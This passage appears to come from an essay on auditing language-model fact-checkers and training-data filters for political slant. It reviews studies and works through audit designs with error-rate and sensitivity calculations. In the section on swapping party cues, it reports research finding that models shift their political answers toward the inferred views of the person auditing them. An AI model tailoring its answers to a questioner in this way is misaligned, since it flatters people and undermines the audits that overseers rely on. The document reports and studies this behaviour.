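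Elle's results are harder to reconcile with a general left-leaning bias in reward models. Elle tested seven ordinary reward models, including two of the three that Fulay and colleagues had used, on 493 questions from Pew surveys, and treated each model's scores for the possible answers as its opinions. These opinions were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and they matched poorly with those of groups with more extreme political views. However, a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will resemble a group whose members disagree, so a close match may reflect weak preferences. The TwinViews test measures only which side scores higher, so both results could be right.

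The study by Graham and colleagues comes closest to testing truth training by another method, fine-tuning models on example answers instead of training reward models. One dataset paired 100 food safety questions with scientifically accurate answers, and another paired the same questions with pseudoscientific answers. They also wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, and checked that all were factually defensible.

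The table shows results for Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated the political lean of Gemma's answers to 400 questions on other subjects, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). In a separate test, Gemma had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

| Training answers | Rated lean | Left-leaning choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.582 | 38.6% |
| Accurate food safety | 0.550 | 36.3% |
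| Pseudoscientific food safety | 0.592 | 26.8% |
| Balanced economics | 0.521 | 32.1% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.668 | 45.5% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.543 | 20.7% |

Training on accurate science moved the model to the right on both measures, the opposite of what the 2024 experiment would suggest. The shift was small, and it brought the model closer to the middle of the scale on the rated answers. Each row comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different result.

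The comparison with pseudoscience is closer to the contrast between true and false that Fulay and colleagues used. The model trained on accurate answers was further right than the one trained on pseudoscience by its rated lean, but further left by its choices. The tone of the training answers may have affected these results as much as their accuracy, because a model trained on example answers also picks up their tone.

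The economics results are clearer. Training GPT-4.1 on left- and right-leaning answers moved its rated lean by about 0.20 in opposite directions, and balanced answers moved it about 0.05 to the right. The effect also appeared with human-written text. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on published questions and answers, material from conservative and free-market think tanks moved it 0.07 to the right, and similar material from progressive ones moved it 0.11 to the left. The two collections covered different topics, so the sizes of these shifts aren't comparable. But a developer could move a model in either direction by choosing which defensible answers to include.

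## Do language models judge both parties' claims by the same standard?

Nobody has shown whether current language models judge both American parties' claims by the same standard. Models from 2024 and 2025 wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning news sites more often than other reliable sites, and party labels changed how slightly older models classified political statements. But when researchers attached party labels to claims already known to be true or false, training shifted some models slightly against Republicans and another slightly against Democrats.

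Whether models judge both parties' claims by the same standard matters for training because models now do much of the work of human raters. Llama 3 supplied the scores used to build FineWeb-Edu, and a language model graded Olmo 3's open-ended answers. Even labels that seem to come from people may come partly from models. According to the publication Indicator, automated writers produced about 11% of the "helpful" Community Notes on X in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. A popular model can repeat the same mistake across several companies' corpora and billions of documents, far more than one person could read.

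### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

Users of X can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, or its rival Perplexity, and ask whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 of these requests in English from February to September 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

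This gap is in the same direction as the one in Community Notes. Like a gap in removal rates, it could come from a real difference in accuracy or from more mistakes on Republicans' true posts, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots are biased.

Users also choose which posts to ask about, and both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about Republicans' posts. Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false. If users ask about 80 false and 80 true posts by Republicans, but 40 false and 80 true posts by Democrats, a perfect fact-checker would rate 50% of the Republican posts it checked and 33% of the Democratic ones inaccurate, even though the two parties' posts were equally accurate overall.

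The two chatbots often disagreed about individual posts. When both rated a post, their verdicts matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so a developer using a chatbot to label those posts would get opposite labels depending on which one she picked.

Renault and colleagues also had verdicts from human fact-checkers for 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The chatbots were slightly less reliable than people on posts that people also found hard to judge. The versions of Grok available to developers through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from that among the fact-checkers themselves. All these figures are for the chatbots as they were in 2025.

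A sample of 100 posts is too small to show whether the errors were more common for one party's posts. If 50 posts came from each side, with one human verdict per post, the two agreement rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A model can also agree with fact-checkers because it looked up their verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Standard models without web search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 means that every label matches PolitiFact's. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim. GPT-4o scored up to 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact articles, but each summary included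 PolitiFact's verdict.

A model that copies PolitiFact will also copy any slant in its verdicts, and grading the model against PolitiFact won't reveal it.

The sources that the GPT models cited tended to have high reliability ratings and to lean left, judging by who had shared them on Twitter. Both tendencies remained when DeVerna and colleagues left out PolitiFact. They say the pattern could reflect bias in the model or its search system, or a real correlation between accuracy and political lean, and they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

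### Changing only the party label

A more direct test is to show a model the same statement several times and change only the party cue. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They presented every statement with each of four party names and also with no party. The models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

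The study covered only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average change in their labels compared with the version that named no party.

| Party shown | "Positive" labels | "Negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

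The name of the centre-right People's Party made labels slightly more negative, but this effect was significant only in analyses that adjusted for differences between statements.

Ten people had labelled the same statements in an earlier experiment. The names of the Greens and the Freedom Party influenced them, but those of the two centrist parties did not. Whether party cues affect models more than people depends on the analysis, though Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that they do. The Green label made people 22 points more likely to call a statement positive. It made models 13.9 points more likely to do so in one analysis and 45.6 points in another, which used the method closest to the one used for people.

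It can be reasonable to use the party as a clue to what a statement means. One of the statements, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", could mean more immigration or less, and a reader who knows it comes from the Freedom Party can reasonably guess that it means less. But the party should make no difference when judging whether a claim about last year's asylum figures is true. The experiment shows that these models used party labels, but it doesn't show that they applied different standards of truth.

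*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tested whether models could tell true statements by Democratic and Republican politicians from false ones, with and without the speaker's name and party. GPT-4 and Gemini, both first released in 2023, became slightly more accurate when they had the speaker's name, and adding the party also affected accuracy. However, the party label was always the real one, which can help a model recognise a statement from its training data, so a change in accuracy isn't enough to show partisan treatment.

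### A poster's job and a poster's party

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attached randomly generated social media profiles to claims that PolitiFact had already rated. They mainly studied the effect of the speaker's occupation. For example, the same claim about Connecticut's revenue from slot machines might appear under the profile of a line cook or an accountant.

The researchers compared models before and after post-training, which covers all the fine-tuning and preference training that follows pretraining. At each stage, they measured how likely the model was to answer "False" instead of "True":

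probability of a "false" verdict = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

If this probability is higher for the line cook than for the accountant, the model doubts the poster with the lower-status job more.

Post-training reliably created such doubt only in the two models that used Tülu 3, an open set of training data and methods from the Allen Institute. Meta's post-training did not create it, even though it started from the same base model as one of the Tülu models. Alibaba's and Mistral's methods did not create it either. The table shows how far post-training shifted three of the models, all from 2024 or 2025. The percentage points are approximate and apply when a model is close to undecided about a claim.

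| Model | Post-training | Added doubt of lower-status posters | Change in treatment of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's | −0.1 points | 0.8 points against Republicans |
| Tülu 3 70B, from the same base | Tülu 3 | +0.8 points | 2.6 points against Republicans |
| Olmo 2 32B | Based on Tülu 3 | +0.9 points | 1.0 points against Democrats |

The occupation effect is tiny, but it appeared in three separate runs with Olmo 2 and was larger than the change in the models' reactions to irrelevant details such as a poster's star sign. Changing the job changed the final verdict in only about 2% of otherwise identical pairs. Before post-training, these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 points. Afterwards they nearly balanced out, so the main change in Olmo 2's yes-or-no answers was the loss of this slight leniency.

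The change began when Olmo 2 was trained on example conversations. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 of them for a cause and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubting replies. A developer who checked the training data for prejudice against cooks or warehouse workers would probably have found none, so finding none is weak evidence that a model treats speakers equally.

The party results come from a secondary analysis of 552 politically neutral claims. Profiles included the words "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican", or had no party label. The two models built on Llama moved against Republicans and Olmo 2 moved against Democrats, so AlDahoul and Zaki suggest that the direction depends on the base model rather than the post-training. This is weak evidence because, with only three models moving in random directions, the two Llama models would move together and Olmo 2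 the other way a quarter of the time.

The figures also measure how much training changed the way models treat the parties, not how the finished models treat them. A model that began by doubting Democrats more than Republicans could become more doubtful of Republicans and end up neutral. In earlier work for the same project, training changed reactions to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour by about 1.2 points, a larger shift than two of the three for party.

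The wording of the labels also makes the results harder to interpret. In three model families, posts from a "Proud Democrat" got fewer "false" verdicts than posts with no label. The models might favor Democrats, or they might give fewer "false" verdicts to any poster who volunteers personal information.

AlDahoul and Zaki used neutral claims because a party label can interact with the content of a political claim. A Republican who admits that a Republican policy failed may be more believable than a Democrat who says the same thing. Using only neutral claims avoids this complication, but it also means the test can't show how the models treat the two parties' claims about immigration or taxes.

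On October 10, 2026, the researchers ran the occupation test on seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them doubted lower-status posters more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 doubted them slightly less. The test did not vary the party, so it doesn't show whether these newer models treat Democrats and Republicans alike. AlDahoul and Zaki also mention an October 2026 project by Zhanar Lamasheva that swaps party labels on PolitiFact claims, but they don't report its results.

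In the commercial test, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims false when they had to give one-word verdicts without a profile. PolitiFact tends to choose claims that sound doubtful, so the models would probably make fewer mistakes with ordinary text. Still, a filter that made this mistake at the same rate would discard most of the true statements it checked.

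These results help to show how large a party gap an even-handed model should produce. AlDahoul and Zaki report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims labelled false and the share of true claims labelled true. This gives c − f (the catch rate minus the false removal rate), the factor by which an even-handed filter shrinks a gap in base rates:

c − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

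GPT-5.4 mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.62, so its c − f is 0.24. If one party's claims were false 10 points more often, the model should reject them only 2.4 points more often. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, the figure is 5.8 points. A large gap between the parties is therefore more reason to suspect slant in an inaccurate model than in an accurate one.

### Models' ratings of news sites

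Developers can also ask a model to rate whole websites. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, giving them only the web addresses. The models were 2024 versions from OpenAI, Google and Meta. On the sites that all nine rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with a combined list of expert ratings.

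The models therefore seem to share errors, so replacing one company's model with another's might not remove them. Some errors came from confusing one organization with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

Yang and Menczer also compared ratings across 2,683 sites with known partisan audiences and found a liberal bias in all nine models. When they told a model that it identified as a Republican or a Democrat, its ratings shifted in favour of that party's sites. A developer could therefore change which sites a filter keeps by changing one sentence of its instructions.

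In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) measured errors more directly. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 from 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025, the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and compared the models' verdicts with NewsGuard's. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but were less accurate on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly classed 32% of the reliable sites as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

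Among the sites NewsGuard considered reliable, all six models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This is better evidence of slant than a gap in removal rates, because it compares the models' mistakes on sites that experts had approved. If NewsGuard is too harsh on the right, as many conservatives believe, the right-leaning sites it approves should be especially reliable, and the models' errors would be harder to justify.

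But "reliable" covers a wide range of scores. If approved right-leaning sites mostly score just above NewsGuard's cut-off and approved left-leaning ones score near the top, an even-handed model would still wrongly reject right-leaning sites more often. Models did reject most borderline sites in another rating system: GPT-4o mini rejected 75% of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated medium-credibility, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 77%. Comparing left- and right-leaning sites with the same NewsGuard score would show how much of the difference remains.

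Loru and colleagues don't think the models have partisan preferences. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training text, so models may mistake legitimate right-leaning journalism for conspiracy sites that use similar words. The models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" among the homepage words that had determined their verdict when they rejected a site. Whatever the cause, a reliable conservative site that the models misjudged would still be excluded from the corpus.

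The models also seemed to rely heavily on reputation. Loru and colleagues used F1, which combines precision with the catch rate and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 with the homepage text and 0.77 with only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the text and 0.78 with only the address. If a model learns little from reading the page, its rating is unlikely to improve when a site starts publishing more accurate articles.

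Some newer models come closer to the experts. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested Llama 3.3, Mixtral and GPT-OSS 120B, which date from 2023 to 2025, on 27 American and 20 German outlets. All three agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check. Their ratings of American outlets were also closer to the views of people on the centre-left than to those of other political groups, but their ratings of German outlets showed no such common pattern. The test was easy, however, because the 47 outlets are well known, and the models may have seen the experts' ratings in training. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another rating service, in 1.8% of its explanations.

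### When the outlet's name changes but the text does not

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an outlet's name from that of its articles. For each of 3,855 news events, the researchers gave a model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked it to choose one. Then they swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged. They tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small.

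Most of the models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. Right-leaning articles were favoured more when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smallest models had weaker preferences. Telling a model not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased its preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

The task had no correct answer, so Khan and colleagues can't say whether the preference made the choices less accurate. An outlet's record is useful evidence when a reader can't check an article. But the preference would be harmful in a factuality filter meant to judge a page's content, because two pages with the same text could get different scores.

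A source's reputation can also change the verdict on a single claim. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested a fact-checking model on evidence labelled as high, medium or low trust, then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence. In one example, raising the trust label on one source was enough to reverse the verdict on a claim about social distancing at a funeral. Many of the labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any slant in its site ratings could affect which claims the model accepts, including claims the evidence could have settled.

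### False claims about Germany's parties

A German study shows why it matters whether a claim is made by a party or is about one. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked models loaded questions about the positions of four parties in the 2024 European election. One question was whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD does favour them, so a good answer would correct the false premise.

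GPT-4o corrected the false premise in 38.1% of its answers, accepted it in 41.4%, and was vague in the rest. It corrected false claims about the AfD more often than those about other parties, even on AfD positions where it answered direct questions poorly. On positions where it answered direct questions well, it corrected the premise in all three attempts for 57% of the questions about the AfD and 52% of those about the Left party, Die Linke.

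Lachenmaier and colleagues consider two explanations: a bias against the AfD and a tendency to challenge claims about controversial parties. The high figure for Die Linke fits the second explanation, as does a companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025). In that study, GPT did best on questions about the AfD and a politically distant party, and worse when the two parties were similar. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested only models released in April and May 2024.

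Correcting a falsehood about the AfD's programme doesn't harm the AfD, and an accurate model should correct falsehoods about every party. The result would suggest slant against the AfD if GPT-4o also rejected true statements about it more often than true statements about other parties. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to questions with true premises but did not analyse them.

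## How can an audit separate accuracy from slant?

An audit can separate accuracy from slant by measuring how often a filter removes true documents from each side. If the filter removes true right-leaning documents more often than true left-leaning ones, a higher rate of falsehoods on the right can't explain the gap. Biased true/false labels could explain it, so the auditor also has to work out how biased the labels would need to be to produce a gap that large.

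Removals can become uneven in several ways, and no single test covers them all. The table lists six designs.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the party cue | Verdicts on the same claim with different party labels | Bias for or against a named party |
| Use claims of known truth | Error rates on each side | Slant in the filter, whatever its cause |
| Relabel with different panels | Results of the same audit with each panel's labels | Label bias |
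| Sample from all documents | Results from a random sample and from fact-checkers' archives | Uneven selection of what gets checked |
| Match on topic and style | Removal rates of similar documents | Crude proxies for accuracy |
| Retrain | Models trained with the filter, without it, and after random removal | The filter's effect on the finished model |

### Swapping the party cue

To test for slant, an auditor needs claims that she already knows to be true or false. She gives the model copies of each claim that differ only in the party label. If the model's verdicts on the copies differ, accuracy can't explain the difference. Models can change their answers from one run to the next, so Vallejo Vera and Driggers put each version of their statements to each model ten times.

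The test suits models whose input identifies the speaker, but few web pages state their author's party. A filter could penalise conservative vocabulary even if the word "Republican" did not affect its scores, and this test would not detect the penalty.

An audit that finds no difference in how a model treats the parties also needs to check that its test could have detected one. AlDahoul and Zaki included profiles showing that the poster had two earlier posts rated false. If a model's verdicts don't change even with that information, its equal treatment of the parties is weak evidence of fairness. Five of the 11 combinations of model family and size they tried failed this check or another basic one. The one-word verdicts of three commercial models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, barely changed with the poster's record. The record did affect their answers when they had to rate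 each claim from 0 to 100, so an auditor who collected only one-word verdicts could have mistaken an insensitive test for a fair model.

The auditor's wording can also act as a party cue. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which the parties disagree. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Most questions were about opinions, so judgments about facts may shift less. Still, an auditor should describe herself the same way in every copy, then repeat the test with a different description.

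### Comparing error rates on claims of known truth

The most direct design uses documents from the pool that the filter works on. A panel judges whether each document is true, and the auditor keeps 1,000 documents judged true from each ideological lean. She then runs the filter on them and counts how many it removes from each lean.

In case B, where the filter is slanted, it removes about 20 of the left-leaning documents and 61 of the right-leaning ones, a gap of 4.1 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is:

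√(0.020 × 0.980 / 1,000 + 0.061 × 0.939 / 1,000) = 0.009, or 0.9 points

The 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 200 documents from each side, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the audit would miss the gap in case B almost half the time. In case A, the filter removes about 20 documents from each side. With correct labels, the audit can distinguish two filters with identical removal counts.

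The auditor should repeat the test with false documents, because a filter can also favour one side by catching fewer of its false documents. In both cases the filter catches 80% of the false documents on each side, so this test would show no gap.

Errors in the labels for lean can also hide slant. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when audits guess people's race, wrong guesses tend to shrink the measured disparities but can also create false ones. Wrong guesses about lean should have a similar effect. If a classifier put 10% of each side's documents on the wrong side, the gap in case B would shrink from 4.1 points to 3.3.

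### How biased would the labels have to be?

The panel is the weak point of this audit. Suppose the filter is the fair one from case A, but the panel labels half of the right-leaning falsehoods true. Of the 100,000 right-leaning documents, 90,000 are true and 10,000 are false, so the panel labels 95,000 true, and 5,000 of these (5.3%) are false.

A sample of 1,000 of these "true" documents contains about 53 false ones. The filter removes 42 of them, along with 19 of the 947 that are actually true, for a total of 61, the same as in case B. The panel's other figures also match, since it labels 5% of the right-leaning documents false and the filter removes 80% of those. A larger sample labeled by the same panel would give the same wrong answer.

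Sensitivity analysis asks how biased the labels would have to be to explain a result. Let q be the share of the "true" sample that is really false. As before, c is the catch rate and f the false removal rate:

measured removal rate of "true" documents = f + q × (c − f)

q × (c − f) has to equal 4.1 points to explain the whole gap. With c at 80% and f at 2%, q must be 5.3%. The auditor can't observe q, but she can calculate what f would be for different amounts of bias. The table assumes that the panel labels left-leaning documents correctly.

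| Right-leaning falsehoods that the panel calls true | False documents in the "true" sample of 1,000 | Actual false removal rate, right | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.1% | 4.1 points |
| 25% | 18 | 4.8% | 2.8 points |
| 40% | 35 | 3.4% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 53 | 2.0% | None |

The panel would have to miss half of the right's falsehoods and none of the left's to explain the whole gap. If the true gap is 2.4 points, the lower end of the interval, missing about 37% of the right's would be enough. In the survey by Appel and colleagues, Republicans misjudged about a third of the false headlines that suited their party, but also about a fifth of those that suited Democrats, and these errors partly cancel out. A politically mixed panel is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though a very partisan one might.

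The calculation also assumes that the filter catches 80% of the falsehoods the panel missed. If those falsehoods are subtle and the filter catches only 40% of them, the panel would have to miss about 67% of the right's falsehoods to explain the gap.

In other settings, much less bias is enough to change an audit's conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues asked what share of white defendants must have reoffended without being arrested to overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race. A share of 4% could be enough, depending on those defendants' scores, and 7% would be enough whatever their scores were. For a similar tool in Pennsylvania that appeared to be miscalibrated, a share of 3% could explain all of the apparent miscalibration.

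*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other kinds of error and applied it to 14 standard datasets. In one audit, wrong labels for 5% of people and missing data for another 5% were enough to stop the auditor from ruling out the greatest possible unfairness. Comparisons of precision were the most fragile, followed by comparisons of error rates. Comparisons of removal rates were the least fragile, but they can't distinguish case A from case B. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible, so they can see which later assumptions drive the result.

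### Relabelling with panels of different politics

The auditor can have a left-leaning panel and a right-leaning panel label the same documents, preferably without seeing the outlet's name, and repeat the audit with each set of labels. That way, she doesn't have to guess how biased a single panel is.

Suppose each panel calls half of its own side's falsehoods true and judges everything else correctly. A positive gap means the filter removes more true right-leaning documents than true left-leaning ones.

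| | Actual gap | Measured with the left-leaning panel | Measured with the right-leaning panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | −2.0 points | +4.1 points |
| Case B | +4.1 points | +2.1 points | +6.0 points |

In both cases, the actual gap lies between the two panels' results. The auditor can conclude that the filter is slanted in case B, where that range excludes zero, but not in case A, where it includes zero. Even in case B, she doesn't know exactly how large the slant is.

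These bounds hold only if each panel's errors favour its own side. If both panels distrust informal writing, for example, both could wrongly label the same true documents false, and the actual gap could lie outside the range. If the panels are extremely partisan, the range will also be too wide to be useful, and the auditor could restrict the test to claims she can check against public records.

Label sources that agree may share the same errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a method for finding every combination of accuracies consistent with a set of judges' answers, including combinations in which the judges make the same mistakes. If two judges give different true/false verdicts on 20% of documents, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. But if they agree on every document, they could both be right every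 time or both be wrong every time.

Language models often share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 or so items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives:

effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

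Choosing better models may not reduce shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, as did models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between two different kinds of automatic judge. Asking five chatbots whether a page is true may therefore give a developer little more information than asking two. A mixed human panel and a set of official records are less likely to share a mistake, provided the panel didn't look up its answers in the same fact-checks the auditor is using.

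### Sampling from all documents

An auditor can avoid depending on which claims fact-checkers chose to check by drawing documents at random from the unfiltered pool and having a panel judge their accuracy. If the error rates differ from those she finds using claims from fact-checkers' archives, uneven selection by the fact-checkers is a likely reason.

Clemm von Hohenberg drew his news items at random and replaced unsuitable ones, such as opinion pieces, with further random draws. He also excluded fact-checkers that publish only "false" verdicts.

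All 40 of his Google News items were true. That result is consistent with a real share of falsehoods as high as 7%, so an auditor needs a much larger sample to compare base rates. Catch rates are harder still to estimate, because they depend only on the false documents. In case A, a random sample of 1,000 left-leaning documents contains about 50 false ones, which gives the catch rate a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The auditor can get more false documents for the same effort by sampling low-scoring pages more heavily and then giving each of them less weight in the results.

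Random sampling doesn't fix biased labels, and may make them worse, since the panel has to judge obscure claims that no fact-checker has covered. The auditor also has to choose the right pool to sample from. Fawkes and colleagues describe a company whose reputation for discrimination keeps women from applying, so an audit of its applicants could find nothing wrong. Similarly, a random sample of crawled pages can't show how the absence of sites that block crawlers skewed the crawl.

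### Matching documents on topic and style

To test whether a filter reacts to style, the auditor pairs each left-leaning document with a right-leaning one on the same topic, of similar length and formality. She then compares how often the filter removes the left-leaning and right-leaning documents in these pairs. If a gap in the full pool disappears among the pairs, topic or style probably caused it. If the gap remains, the cause is something she didn't match on, which could be accuracy or slant.

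An audit that matches on too many features can miss slant. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminated by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination. Similarly, a filter that removed every page containing "death tax", a conservative name for the estate tax, would look fair to an auditor who compared only pages that used the same phrases.

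Statistical adjustment can replace exact pairs, but it depends on the labels for lean. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) adjusted for topic in 9,830 news articles to estimate how an article's tone towards a subject affects the lean a rater assigns to the article. When language models supplied the labels without special training, the estimated effects were roughly two to three times as large as with expert labels. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the tone and the label. An audit of a filter would similarly have to assume that matched documents from the two sides are equally accurate.

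The outcome test avoids that assumption by comparing the precision of removals from each side. In case A, precision is lower for the left, so the test would suggest slant against the left even though the filter has none.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate this problem with the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. 71% of borrowers in one group and 64% in the other repay, because more people in the first group are well above the threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the same problem can make outcome tests misleading in practice.

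Gaebler and Goel solve this by combining two tests. Evidence that a filter is slanted against the right would require both a higher removal rate for right-leaning documents than for left-leaning ones and a lower share of false documents among those removed. Case B meets both conditions. The filter removed 9.8% of right-leaning documents, and 41% of those removed were false, compared with 5.9% and 68% for left-leaning documents. In case A the two tests conflict, so the auditor draws no conclusion.

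They prove that the combined test is right whenever both parts agree, under two conditions. The filter must remove the documents that seem most likely to be false, and the share of documents that lean right must steadily rise or steadily fall as the estimated chance of being false rises. The second condition can fail if one side's falsehoods are easier to recognise. In another of their lending examples, the bank again uses the same threshold for everyone, but one group gets fewer loans (38% against 50%) and repays more often (67% against 62%), so the combined test wrongly finds discrimination.

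The condition held approximately in their data on lending, education and criminal justice, but they did not test it on documents. The combined test also needs unbiased labels, because it would find nothing with the biased labels that hid the slant in case B.

### Retraining with a matched control

None of these designs shows how a filter affects the finished model. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political stances correlate with those in their training data, but only an experiment can show how much a filter changes a model's stances.

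The auditor makes three corpora from one pool of documents: one with the filter, one without it, and a control from which she removes documents at random. The control must lose as many documents from each group (left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral) as the filtered corpus does. In case A, it would lose 5,900 left-leaning documents and 9,800 right-leaning ones, chosen at random within each group. She then trains a copy of the same model on each corpus and compares the copies' factual accuracy and political answers.

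The difference between the unfiltered model and the control shows the combined effect of changing the political mix and training on slightly less text. The difference between the filtered model and the control shows the effect of which documents the filter picked within each side. If the filtered model is more accurate than the control but has the same political stances, the filter is improving accuracy without an extra political effect. If the filtered model is further left than the control, the filter may be removing the right's most distinctive arguments. The experiment can't show whether the removed documents were true, so it can't replace an audit of error rates.

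In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) show the value of a random control. They used a filter to remove suspected labelling errors from Russian datasets and, for comparison, removed the same number of examples at random. On the largest dataset, classifiers trained on the two versions scored almost the same (0.9320 with the filter and 0.9325 with random removal, where 1 is perfect). On the smallest, the filter did far better (0.6578 against 0.5230).

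The random-removal control matched the number of examples the filter removed but not their mix of labels. On the middle dataset, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples the filter removed were sentences labelled ungrammatical or otherwise unacceptable, although such sentences were a minority of the dataset. Random removal would have taken mostly acceptable sentences, so part of the difference between the classifiers could come from the changed balance. A political audit with the same kind of control would not separate the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of removing more text from one side.

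An audit needs more than one training run for each corpus to distinguish the effect of the corpus from chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the data. Their overall scores on one test of social stereotypes had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. If political scores vary as much as the overall scores did, two single runs would have to differ by about 3.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With ten runs for each corpus, a difference of about 1.1 points would be enough.

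Yahia and colleagues also found that the same quality filter raised the overall stereotype score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on another. Each figure comes from single runs, so at least the smaller one could be due to chance. Still, a developer should not assume that a filter's effect on one corpus will carry over to another.

Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on web text with and without five filters. Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better when trained on unfiltered text than with any of the filters. The study measured how well the models predicted text, not their politics, but a filter's political effect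 could also change with model size. Retraining a frontier model several times would be extremely expensive, so an auditor would probably have to retrain smaller models of several sizes and look for a trend.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can't judge an audit without five pieces of information. The table fills them in for the audit of case B.

| Item | Entry for case B |
|---|---|
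| Population | 200,000 documents before filtering, half from each lean, with the method used to label lean |
| Label source | Who judged truth, their politics, and whether they could see the outlet or the filter's decision |
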